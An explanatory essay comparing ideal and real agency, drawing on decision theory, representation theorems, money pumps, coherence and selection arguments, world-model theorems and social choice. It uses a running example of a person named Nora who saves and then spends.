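# Ideal agents, agent clusters and existing agents: whether theories of ideal agency describe humans and other real systems

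## Two purposes for a theory of agency

A theory of rational agency describes how a system with goals would act if it made no mistakes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all use such theories, which center on the ideal agent, a system that has fully consistent beliefs and preferences and always takes the action best for its goals given those beliefs. An existing agent is a physical system that people describe as having goals, such as a person, an animal or a market, even if it is far from ideal. People, animals and companies all fall short of the ideal. Researchers still use it to explain and predict existing agents, but disagree about whether they should.

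Suppose Nora wants to save money. She tells her friends so, and every payday she moves 500 dollars into a savings account. But by the end of most months she has moved it back and spent it.

On one description, Nora is a faulty ideal agent. She has a single consistent set of goals, in which saving ranks above spending, but she fails to act on them when she forgets, miscalculates or gives in. On a second description, she is a cluster of simpler agents. One part of her wants savings, another wants a new phone, and which of them controls what she does depends on whether it is payday or Saturday afternoon. On a third, her body and brain are a physical system that observers find it useful to call an agent, because "she wants to save" predicts some of what it does. They need not assume that the system contains a consistent set of goals.

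All three descriptions can fit the same bank statements, but they differ on what Nora really wants. On the first, that question has one answer, and on the second it has at least two. On the third, the answer is whatever set of wants best predicts her behavior, which may depend on the purpose of the person predicting.

Philosophers have mostly taken the first route. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) observes that recent philosophers of agency have largely tried to characterise an agent that is "always and one-hundred-percent an agent", though not necessarily a successful or morally attractive one. They grant that real agency is defective or incomplete, but assert or presume that the way to understand it is through the ideal.

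### The basic terms

Suppose Nora has 500 dollars at the end of the month and can either leave it in the account or buy a phone. She thinks there is a 20% chance that her car will break down next month. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better-liked outcomes get higher numbers. Say hers gives 8 to a new phone and a working car, 7 to savings and a working car, 6 to savings and a broken car that she can afford to repair, and 0 to a new phone and a broken car that she can't. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

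- Save: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.8
- Buy the phone: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.4

An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the higher figure, so here it saves. If Nora put the chance of a breakdown at 10%, the figures would be 6.9 for saving and 7.2 for buying, and the maximiser would buy the phone. It would do so at any chance below one in seven. So buying the phone doesn't by itself show that Nora made a mistake, since she may think her car is unlikely to break down.

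A policy is the full rule for how a system acts, or how likely it is to take each action, after every possible history of inputs. A single choice is one entry in that policy. Nora's policy covers months with a sale, months without one, and histories that will never happen to her. An ideal agent's policy picks the best action after every possible history.

Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), says in its reference page *Ideal agent* that there won't be a single ideal agent. One can define the best agent that any computer could run, the best that could run in a reasonable time, or the one that maximises utility given a simplified picture of the world. Dovetail also separates ideal behaviour from ideal structure. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which links consistent choices to a utility function, concerns only behaviour, and covers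 only a collection of independent choices, not behaviour over time. Dovetail reserves "utility maximiser" for something whose internal algorithm maximises utility by construction. The difference matters for Nora, who might choose as if she were maximising something without running such an algorithm.

The most complete formal ideal is AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI is separate from its environment, sending it actions and receiving observations that include a reward. It starts with a probability for every environment that a computer could simulate, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. In Dovetail's view, there may also be no agent with the next-highest expected utility after the uncomputable ideal, just as there is no largest rational number below pi.

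### The 2019 exchange on agent clusters

A post from 22 August 2019 states the cluster view briefly, separating irreducible agents from agent clusters. It was written during a summer programme for fellows run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) records that everyone attending had a whole day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

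An irreducible agent, in that post, directly optimises one very simple utility function, so it always takes whichever of two actions has more utility. The author admitted that the concept still lacked a precise definition, but thought it was what people usually mean when they discuss agents in the abstract. Humans, by contrast, seemed to be at least partly collections of smaller agent-like parts whose goals sometimes conflict. An agent cluster is the result of joining several irreducible agents in some reasonable way, and the post offered two ways to do this.

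The first uses a meta-agent, which switches the other agents on and off by some criterion. Whichever agent is on decides what the whole system does. In Nora's case the switch might be a rule as crude as "the saver acts on paydays, the spender acts in shops". The author noted that if the meta-agent has its own utility function, the cluster seems to collapse into one irreducible agent that uses the others as tools. It might be possible to avoid this problem by having the meta-agent follow simple rules that don't amount to a utility function. Such a cluster might even approximate, using few resources, a utility function too complicated for it to store.

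The second way is to have the agents vote. Each ranks the available actions by its own utility function, and a voting rule turns the rankings into one action. An obvious worry is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of voters. The author did not think this ruled out voting, because a cluster only needs a rule that works for its own members. A meta-agent could also combine the two designs by activating several agents at once and letting only those vote.

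The post left three questions open. The first is whether the switching and voting designs are equivalent, and whether they cover every reasonable cluster. The second is what it would mean for a cluster to be coherent. One suggestion was that a cluster is coherent if its members make it possible to satisfy Arrow's conditions. The third is which simple conditions on the members' utility functions would guarantee coherence. The post contains no mathematics and is valuable for its vocabulary. Later work on committees and votes answers some of the questions exactly.

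Three people replied. One pointed to markets as systems that can resist exploitation without having a utility function. Another listed ways in which a real agent can fall short of the ideal even without internal conflict. It has limited computing power. It may need more experience to learn than a perfect learner would. It may be coherent only in some of the situations it could meet, as Nora might be with groceries but not with electronics. It may also be unsure of its own utility function, and choose actions that do tolerably well even under the candidate function that rates them lowest.

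The remaining reply rejected the division itself. It held that if there is a dichotomy, it lies between abstract or ideal agents and physical "agents". A physical agent such as a human need not resemble a cluster of ideal agents, because it need not contain any ideal agent or parts of one. The people modelling it are the ones who call it an agent. The reply connected the two sides through the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It also noted that the word "agent" alone excludes little, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if such a function may rank entire histories of the world. It suggested thinking of agent models as languages in which some behaviours are short to describe and others long. The reply states this position in a few lines with hardly any argument,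 but it shifts the dispute from what Nora consists of to what a description of her is for.

### Designing agents and describing them

The following month John Wentworth, a researcher in the same field, published *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, which gives two reasons for wanting a theory of agency, both from work on artificial intelligence. The first is to build artificial agents that perform well in as many environments as possible and keep their goals as they modify themselves. The second is to build machines that understand humans, which requires an account of how things made of atoms can "want" anything, and of how to work out those wants from what one can physically observe.

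The two purposes require different kinds of theorem. A designer needs only one design that works, so an existence result, which presents a system with the desired properties, is useful to them. Someone describing existing agents needs a characterisation result, which shows that every system with certain properties must also have a certain form. For example, "there is an even prime number" is an existence result, and the number 2 is enough to prove it. "Every prime above 2 is odd" is a characterisation result, so its proof needs an argument that covers all those primes.

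The two purposes also call for opposite trade-offs between strong properties and wide coverage. A designer should ask for the strongest properties available, and it doesn't matter if most agent-like things in the world lack them. Someone who wants to describe existing agents should look for a theory that covers as many real systems as possible, and can accept weak properties as long as they are realistic.

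Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It gives a reasoner with finite resources sensible beliefs about logic, and he counts it as a major step forward for designing agents. He thinks it helps very little in describing existing ones, because bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors, and humans probably don't either, though that is more debatable.

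He sorted the field's open problems in the same way. Handing a task to a more capable successor that will respect one's goals is mainly a problem for designers. Detecting agents in an environment, and determining whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture, are mainly problems for those describing existing systems. Both groups face the problem of how a system can model a world that contains it. His own interest had begun with organisms, neural networks and markets, while most of the MIRI researchers he knew were thinking about design, and he suspected that this difference explained many of his disagreements with them. One commenter who shared his interest thought he had understated the gap between the two purposes, because description requires choosing the right level of detail for each context as well as finding a model that fits humans.

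If Wentworth is right about the two purposes, Nora's spending is no objection to using expected utility theory as a plan for building something. The theory's success as a plan also gives us no reason to believe that it describes Nora.

### Normative and descriptive work

*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (MacDermott, 2023) uses the distinction to classify research in the field. Normative research is about how to build an ideal agent in principle. ("Normative" here refers to standards of good reasoning, not morality.) Descriptive research is about trying to understand the agents we find in the world. At its most ambitious, it would start from a description that doesn't mention goals, such as a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and work out what the squirrel wants and believes, if anything.

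MacDermott sums up the normative branch as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI" and takes its list of problems from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey that contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same stuff as the rest of it, she can alter herself, and no fixed line separates her inputs and outputs from everything else.

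Emmy has trouble even with choices that look trivial. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, cares only about the money, and knows her own workings well enough to be certain she will take the ten. The usual method calculates the expected utility of taking the five by conditioning on her taking it. She assigns that event a probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero. A program that searches for proofs about its own actions can do worse. If it proves that taking the ten would bring nothing, it takes the five. Since it then never takes the ten, the statement "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true simply because its first half is false. *Embedded Agency* uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show that the program can find this proof and that more computing time doesn't help. So the ideal is a demanding standard for a physical system, and in some cases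 it also fails to define the best action.

To the survey's four problems MacDermott added a descriptive list. Four of its five entries have a rough counterpart:

| Problems for an ideal agent, or its builder | Problems for someone modelling an existing agent |
|---|---|
| Decision theory: which implications of a choice count when the chooser is part of the world | I/O channels: what in a physical system counts as an observation or an action |
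| Embedded world-models: how to model a world larger than oneself | Internal components: what an agent contains besides goals and a world-model, and how the parts work |
| Robust delegation: how to make sure that successors keep one's goals | Future agents: how an agent relates to its later self, and how far goals carry over |
| Subsystem alignment: how to stop one's parts from pursuing agendas of their own | Subagents and superagents: when parts or groups are agents, and how their goals relate |
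| No counterpart | Identifying agents: which parts of the world contain agents, and how close they come to the ideal |

The left column lists obstacles for the agent, and the right column lists obstacles for the person observing it. The entry in the last row has no counterpart because a designer can stipulate that the system is an agent. Under that heading, MacDermott also asked whether we should expect models of agency to be as accurate as physics or to be a rough guide like economics.

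MacDermott thought there was a reasonable case for studying ideal agency first, since the ideal may be much easier to understand than agency in practice and may supply most of the insight. A commenter, DragonGod, thought the normative programme largely misguided, arguing that theory developed without data mostly fails to describe reality and that which kinds of reasoning work well depends on facts about our particular universe. DragonGod suspected that expected utility maximisation is "anti-natural" to generally intelligent behaviour in our universe, and expected descriptive models to be more tractable even for people who want to build things. Both relied on their judgement of how the research was likely to go and offered no other evidence.

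Another commenter, leogao, linked a paper with a different ordering. As MacDermott summarised it, building an agent from the ground up requires understanding just one agent, while predicting agents in general requires understanding all of them, so the second task is a much stronger version of the first. MacDermott was not convinced, arguing that writing a perfect chess program is a different job from summarising how some arbitrary program plays, and that one could attempt the summary without even knowing the rules. The analogy is good, but it doesn't settle how much the ideal helps. Someone with the perfect program can grade every move of a weaker player and describe that player by listing typical errors. The first description of Nora is a list of this kind. Only data on real choosers can show whether such a list would be short and stable or as long as the record of her purchases.

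### Kinds of evidence

Theorems can prove what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, they can show that preferences that obey certain axioms fit a utility function, or that a committee's choices need not fit one. But they don't establish whether Nora obeys the axioms.

Philosophical argument can help clarify what calling something an agent commits us to. The 2021 forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* proposes that people stop debating whether a system is an agent and instead ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given the information available. Researchers have since tried to measure this by comparing how well agent models and mechanical models predict the same behaviour.

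Evidence about a system's internal structure is harder to get than evidence about its behaviour. On the same writing day in 2019, Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem* calls the idea that it probably does a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove. Without some link between behaviour and architecture, we can infer little from a system's sensible choices about what produced them.

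There are also experiments on whether people and animals choose consistently, whether one person's choices look like the work of several agents, and how well rational models predict new choices. These come closest to Nora, but Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that even they have a limit. In ideal theory, the internal parts of an agent are in an important sense interchangeable, whereas the parts are often exactly what a psychologist wants to study. She argues that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that divides the agent into different parts, and that no evidence can distinguish the two.

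## What theorems about ideal agents say about real ones

Many arguments that real agents should resemble expected utility maximisers start from a representation theorem. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known such theorem in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

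### From preferences to numbers

Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. The usual modern version has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
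- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

The proof constructs the utility function from the preferences. In Nora's choice between saving and buying a phone, the best outcome for her is a new phone and a working car, and the worst is a new phone and a broken car that she can't afford to repair. By continuity, some gamble between those two is as good to her as savings and a working car. Suppose that gamble gives her an 87.5% chance of the best outcome, and that the equivalent gamble for savings and a broken car gives her a 75% chance. By independence, we can replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble. If the car has a 20% chance of breaking down, saving is then as good to her as an 85% chance of the best outcome (0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 87.5%).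 Buying the phone gives her an 80% chance of it, so she saves.

Those percentages are her utilities. Multiplying them by 8 gives the familiar 6.8 for saving and 6.4 for buying, but any other zero and unit would work equally well, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The numbers summarise her rankings, and the proof doesn't require her to consult them, or anything like them, when she chooses.

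Leonard Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derives probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as known. As Edward Elliott describes it in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction* (2017), the theorem uses a set of states of the world, a set of outcomes, and a set of acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. Beliefs are inferred from choices between bets. If Nora would rather win a prize if her car breaks down than win the same prize if it rains on Saturday, she considers a breakdown more likely than rain. Savage's axioms again include completeness and transitivity. They also include the sure-thing principle, by which states where two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act she prefers. Savage proved that the preferences of anyone who satisfies all his axioms can be represented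 as maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale.

This requires preferences among many acts. Two states and four outcomes already allow 16 acts, including one that leaves Nora with a working car in the state where her car breaks down. Savage's own proof needs infinitely many states. As Elliott points out, the resulting probabilities also attach only to sets of states, so they don't cover a person's beliefs about her own acts. Nora may be fairly sure on payday that she will move the money back, but Savage's theorem assigns no probability to her doing so.

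Both theorems apply only to agents whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. If one of Nora's preferences breaks an axiom, the theorems imply nothing about her, not even that she is close to being a maximiser. They are more useful for showing that an agent is not ideal. Every expected utility maximiser satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a single violation proves that no utility function over those outcomes fits all her choices. Psychologists have measured many violations.

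### What consistent preferences leave open

Even if Nora satisfied every axiom, it wouldn't follow that she has the beliefs and desires in the representation. As Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his actions, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would put her there, yet he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and utilities, because preferences are its only input. Meacham and Weisberg reply that anyone who objects that no mind could be in such a state is adding an assumption about psychology that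 the theorem doesn't contain.

Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000 by replacing every probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. Nora's 20% for a breakdown becomes 2.8, and her 80% for a working car becomes 8.2. These numbers don't add up as probabilities do, since their sum is 11 and certainty is only 10. Suppose she also uses a different decision rule, in which she multiplies each utility by its *b*, adds the results, and subtracts the unweighted sum of the utilities.

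- Save: (2.8 × 6 + 8.2 × 7) − (6 + 7) = 61.2
- Buy the phone: (2.8 × 0 + 8.2 × 8) − (0 + 8) = 57.6

Each figure is nine times the expected utility, so the new rule ranks all options the same way as the old one. We could not tell from any of Nora's choices whether she has probabilities and maximises expected utility, or has Zynda's numbers and follows the new rule. Savage's uniqueness result holds only if we assume a decision rule and restrict beliefs to probabilities.

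The two sets of numbers put all events in the same order, so one could reply that they are the same beliefs in different units. Philosophers disagree about whether the way beliefs add up is a matter of notation. If it isn't, a complete record of perfectly consistent choices would still not determine what Nora believes.

### Whether real agents approximate the ideal

Scientists often use idealised models that are only roughly true, so perhaps people satisfy the axioms closely enough for the theorems to describe them. Meacham and Weisberg examine this idea after rejecting the stronger claim that people's actual preferences satisfy the axioms and reveal their beliefs and utilities.

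Ordinary shopping counts against the stronger claim. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One can defend the theory by adding the pleasure of a bargain to their utility, or, in Nora's case, by saying that her utility for a phone rises every Saturday and that she always maximises. Meacham and Weisberg object that a utility function that includes every impulse and habit is just whatever is left of preference once belief is taken out. It would also make the advice to maximise expected utility pointless, since nobody could fail to follow it.

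These examples don't refute the claim that people approximately satisfy the axioms, but the claim is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough. They argue that it is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes people better, and that several do. One is cumulative prospect theory, which treats losses differently from gains and lets people weight probabilities unevenly. Expected utility theory does get some rough truths right, but we already knew them without it, such as that people tend to stake more on what they believe more strongly.

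A third option is to claim that if Nora's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the theorem's numbers would describe her beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg think we have no evidence for this claim. People could become consistent in many ways, some of which don't involve probabilities, and psychologists have never met a person who has done it. Even if the claim were true, we would learn nothing from it about the beliefs Nora has now.

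Their standard for a good approximation is demanding. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics, even though physicists have a more accurate theory, because they know where its errors are small. A similar defense of expected utility theory would have to identify the choices for which its errors are small.

Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017), proposes an answer: gambles with only two outcomes. His theorem places no conditions on the rest of a person's preferences. Following a strategy that Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s, he measures beliefs in three steps. The first is to find an event that Nora treats as 50–50, which she does if she doesn't care whether she wins the better prize when it happens or when it doesn't. The second is to use gambles on such events to compare the gaps between her utilities. The third is to see where a gamble on any other claim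 P falls between its two prizes:

belief in P = (utility of the gamble − utility of the worse prize) ÷ (utility of the better prize − utility of the worse prize)

If an agent values a gamble on P at three quarters of the way from the worse prize to the better one, her degree of belief in P is 0.75.

These beliefs don't have to be probabilities. In Elliott's example, someone believes P to degree 0.75 but "P or Q" only to degree 0.25, which is incoherent because "P or Q" is true whenever P is. The axioms allow this because they mostly ignore logical relations between claims, though they do require her to give the same degree of belief to claims she treats as equivalent. Elliott notes that a further axiom could rule out such beliefs when she recognises that one claim implies the other.

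The least plausible axiom, in his view, says that a gamble on P must lie the same fraction of the way from the worse prize to the better one for every pair of prizes. Without it, the theorem gives a range for a person's degree of belief in P. If the gamble lies halfway up for one pair and a quarter of the way up for another, a person who roughly follows expected utility probably has a degree of belief in P between 0.25 and 0.5.

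Elliott also lists what would have to be true for any such theorem to reveal Nora's actual beliefs. Her preferences must satisfy the axioms, and she must really follow the decision rule. Her beliefs and utilities must have the mathematical form the theorem assumes. Any idealised conditions, such as her being sober and having time to think, must leave those beliefs and utilities largely unchanged. All of these are empirical claims. He thinks people in normal conditions probably come close to satisfying most of his axioms, but says that reasoning alone can't settle this.

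This is a good reply to part of the objection. Some famous experiments against expected utility theory need gambles with three outcomes, so they don't bear on his theorem, which covers only gambles with two. He also notes that the rival theories mostly keep the same basic form, in which people choose the option with the highest belief-weighted average utility, and add things like attitudes to risk. But the restriction to two outcomes also limits what the theorem can explain. A single decision about the phone and the car is a two-outcome gamble, so the theorem applies to it. Nora's monthly habit of saving and then spending is harder to fit in, because the theorem starts from one fixed ranking and hers seems to change between payday and the weekend.

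Neth's *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) offers another representation theorem for partly irrational agents, with weak rationality assumptions. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) agrees with Meacham and Weisberg that the probabilities constructed from a person's preferences need not match their degrees of belief, and looks for a way to do decision theory without such constructions.

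### Whether exploitation makes agents coherent

Another argument is that people are inconsistent now but won't stay that way, because inconsistency leads to losses. The standard example is the money pump. Suppose Nora prefers a watch to headphones, a speaker to a watch, and headphones to a speaker, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. No utility function fits these preferences, because headphones would need a higher utility than their own. Nora starts with headphones and $100, and a trader makes her a series of offers.

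| Swap | Nora gives up | Nora receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | headphones and $1 | watch | $99 |
| 2 | watch and $1 | speaker | $98 |
| 3 | speaker and $1 | headphones | $97 |

She now has what she started with and three dollars less. After 99 swaps she has headphones and one dollar, which she pays for the next swap.

This Nora doesn't look ahead. Suppose instead that she does, and that she knows the trader will make at most three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she accepts the speaker, she will then swap it for headphones. She prefers the watch to headphones, so she will refuse the speaker. She therefore pays one dollar for the watch, keeps it, and is happier than when she started.

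The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a trader who comes back after each refusal can pump even someone who plans ahead. The trader always offers Nora a good she prefers to the one she has. She knows she will accept the last offer. At the offer before it, she will therefore end up one step further round the cycle if she accepts than if she refuses. She prefers each good to the one before it, so she accepts that offer too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. After three trades she has headphones and $97 again, even though she planned ahead.

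So the pump can work, but only if the trader knows Nora's preferences and keeps coming back, and Nora keeps the same preferences while she loses money. She loses no money from a cycle among goods that nobody offers her. The example also concerns only transitivity, so the other axioms need separate arguments.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was responding to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would have to look like an expected utility maximiser. Even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function over entire histories of the world. We say that Nora loses in the money pump because we assume she cares about the goods and the cash. If she values a history full of swaps, spending $100 on them is not a loss. Coherence alone therefore doesn't imply that an agent will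 pursue anything we would recognise as a goal. That conclusion requires an extra assumption about what the agent has preferences over.

In her reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepted the logical point but thought it missed how the arguments apply to real systems. Many real systems already care about outcomes to some extent, and their inconsistencies leave them with less of what they care about. If they can notice this and change, they have a reason to. This seems right, but the reason can be weak. If Nora loses a few dollars a month to her inconsistency and would have to think hard about every purchase to remove it, she may be better off leaving it alone.

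In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the mathematical basis of these arguments. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than some available alternative by the agent's own lights. Thornley argued that none of the cited theorems proves this. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, for example, derive a utility function from axioms without reference to dominated strategies. As a counterexample, he described an agent with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Such an agent isn't an expected utility maximiser, but it can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

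John Wentworth and David Lorell responded in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences could often do better by committing in advance to trades that fill in the gaps, so its preferences might not stay incomplete. Sami Petersen then formally analyzed choice rules that protect agents with incomplete preferences from exploitation. Neither work refutes Thornley's claim about the cited theorems. Whether real agents would have both the opportunity and the incentive to complete their preferences is still disputed, and depends on facts about those agents.

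### Whether selection favours a particular kind of agent

Selection can produce consistent behaviour even if no agent notices a loss or decides to change. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed looking for results about which kinds of agent survive in a broad class of environments, whether selected by evolution, a market or the training of a neural network. He hoped such results would reveal how agents act, what parts they have and how those parts fit together.

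One of his examples comes from gambling. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and gamblers can stake any fraction of their wealth on heads at even odds. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten bets, while staking 20% each time gives about 1.5 times. But only 0.6% of the gamblers who stake everything will win all ten bets, and the rest will have nothing. If a million gamblers did this, they would probably all be broke after 30 bets. Staking 20% maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as John Kelly worked out in 1956, and in the long run it almost certainly beats any other fixed fraction. So after many bets, the wealthy gamblers will be those who bet as if they had logarithmic utility functions, though they may not know what a logarithm is.

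Such a result can explain why we find agents of a certain kind, but only where its assumptions hold. These gamblers reinvest their winnings, face the same odds every time, and drop out when they go broke. Evolution selected Nora's ancestors for leaving descendants, in environments without savings accounts, and buying a phone doesn't remove her from the population. The gambling result also covers only behaviour, so the survivors may calculate their bets or just have a habit of betting a fifth of what they own.

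### A theorem about world models

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, came closer to showing what an agent must have inside it. They proved that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This is a characterisation result because it covers every agent that meets the conditions.

The theorem assumes that the environment is a fully observed Markov process, which means that the agent sees the complete state of its world and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The theorem defines an agent as a policy that takes a goal as an input, so the same agent can receive many goals. The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far its performance may fall short of the best possible. If the bound is 10%, and the best possible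 policy would reach a goal 80% of the time, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. It must meet the bound for a large and varied set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state, and for goals built out of several such steps.

The conclusion is that one can approximately recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy. Suppose, for example, that an old car fails to start 20% of the time, and we want to find this figure by watching an agent that never states any probabilities. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways: press a green button and then turn the key 100 times with at most *k* failures, or press a red button and then do the same with more than *k* failures. An agent that wants to succeed presses the button that gives it the better chance.

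We repeat this with different values of *k* to find where the agent's choice changes. The chance of at most 19 failures is 46%, and the chance of at most 20 is 56%, so a perfect agent switches to green at 20. We therefore estimate 20 failures in 100. A much worse agent may choose the less likely way as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch anywhere from 18 to 22, so our estimate would still be within two percentage points. This precision depends on the length of the task. If the agent turned the key only once, we could infer from its choice only that the car starts more often than not.

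In their theorem, Richens and colleagues use an agent's policy and goal to find its world model. They compare this with two more familiar calculations. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, which describes people much better. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents. The original theorem required success at all goals up to a given depth (how far ahead the agent has to reason), while the newer proof requires success only at goals of that depth that combine two subgoals.

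People like Nora do pursue long and unfamiliar plans, and the theorem gives a reason to expect that anyone who does this well across all kinds of goals has accurate information about how their surroundings work. But nobody has shown that humans satisfy the regret bound over the required range of goals, and it is easy to think of goals at which most people would do badly. The theorem may not apply at all to someone who is competent with groceries but hopeless with cars.

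The word "contain" in the title is also weaker than it sounds, because it means only that the information is in the policy, which includes how the agent would respond to goals that nobody ever gives it. An enormous lookup table with the right entries would qualify, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent has a separate component that works as a model. And because the goals come from outside, the result doesn't show whether an agent has one consistent set of goals of its own. It supports part of the ideal theory's account of beliefs, but it doesn't address Nora's problem, which is with her preferences.

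### Whether limited agents will get an elegant theory

Existing agents have limited time, memory and computing power. Expected utility theory is short and general, and some researchers hope for an equally elegant theory of agents with such limits. The forum post *We are confused about agency* argues against the slogan in its title, which is common among people who study the foundations of agency. Its author thinks, with about 65% confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word. Statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already share many powerful concepts for describing agents. Agency may be intricate in the way that life is. Biology has general principles, such as evolution, and hard limits from thermodynamics, but organisms vary greatly and work by different mechanisms.

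One commenter replied that expected utility maximisation has so many anomalies that there is probably a better paradigm yet to be found, much as problems in physics preceded Einstein's work on space and time. The author thought that expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, but saw no reason to expect a single clean theory for limited ones and thought different models might suit different aspects of agency.

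Another commenter appealed to a principle from physics, that a new theory should reproduce the old one in the cases where the old one works. By this reasoning, a full theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author replied that this describes what such a theory would have to look like, but doesn't show that one exists. I think the author is correct. The commenter soon described the disagreement as one about prior expectations.

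A third commenter agreed that no theory would be both elegant and complete, but thought this mattered less than it seemed to. A laptop's operating system has to be complicated because it deals with a keyboard, a screen, a wireless connection and several kinds of memory. But it is built on principles, and someone who knows them can understand it far better than someone who has only the machine code. A theory of people like Nora could also be long and untidy, yet much shorter than a list of everything she does.

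## When several agents together behave as one

If three parts of Nora each have a consistent ranking and decide by majority vote, they can produce the preferences that cost her a dollar a swap, even though those preferences look like those of one very confused agent.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | speaker | watch | headphones |
| Part 2 | watch | headphones | speaker |
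| Part 3 | headphones | speaker | watch |

Parts 1 and 2 vote to swap the headphones for the watch, parts 1 and 3 vote to swap the watch for the speaker, and parts 2 and 3 vote to swap the speaker for the headphones. Each part wins two of the three votes, but together they end up with the headphones they started with and three dollars less. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Because of these cycles, we can't infer from a person's inconsistent choices that any part of that person is inconsistent.

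If the parts vote in rounds, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between the watch and the headphones, and the second is between the winner and the speaker, the speaker wins. If the first vote is between the headphones and the speaker, the watch wins, and if it is between the watch and the speaker, the headphones win. A meta-agent that controlled only the order of the votes could therefore get any of the three results.

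### Arrow's theorem inside one head

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids such trouble in general. His theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it uses four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the group.
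- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.

With a finite number of voters, the only rule that meets all four is a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts the strict preferences of one particular voter.

A cluster can drop the first condition most easily, because its rule only has to work for its own members. Suppose Nora's parts disagree only about how much of her 500 dollars to save. Each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles and the middle favourite wins. If the favourites are 50, 200 and 500 dollars, 200 beats every other amount. Black's result is one answer to the question in the 2019 post of which simple conditions on the members guarantee coherence.

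The fourth condition prevents the rule from using information about how strongly each voter feels. That makes sense in an election, where there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different people's feelings. The parts of one brain might have a common scale, though, because they all compete for control of the same body.

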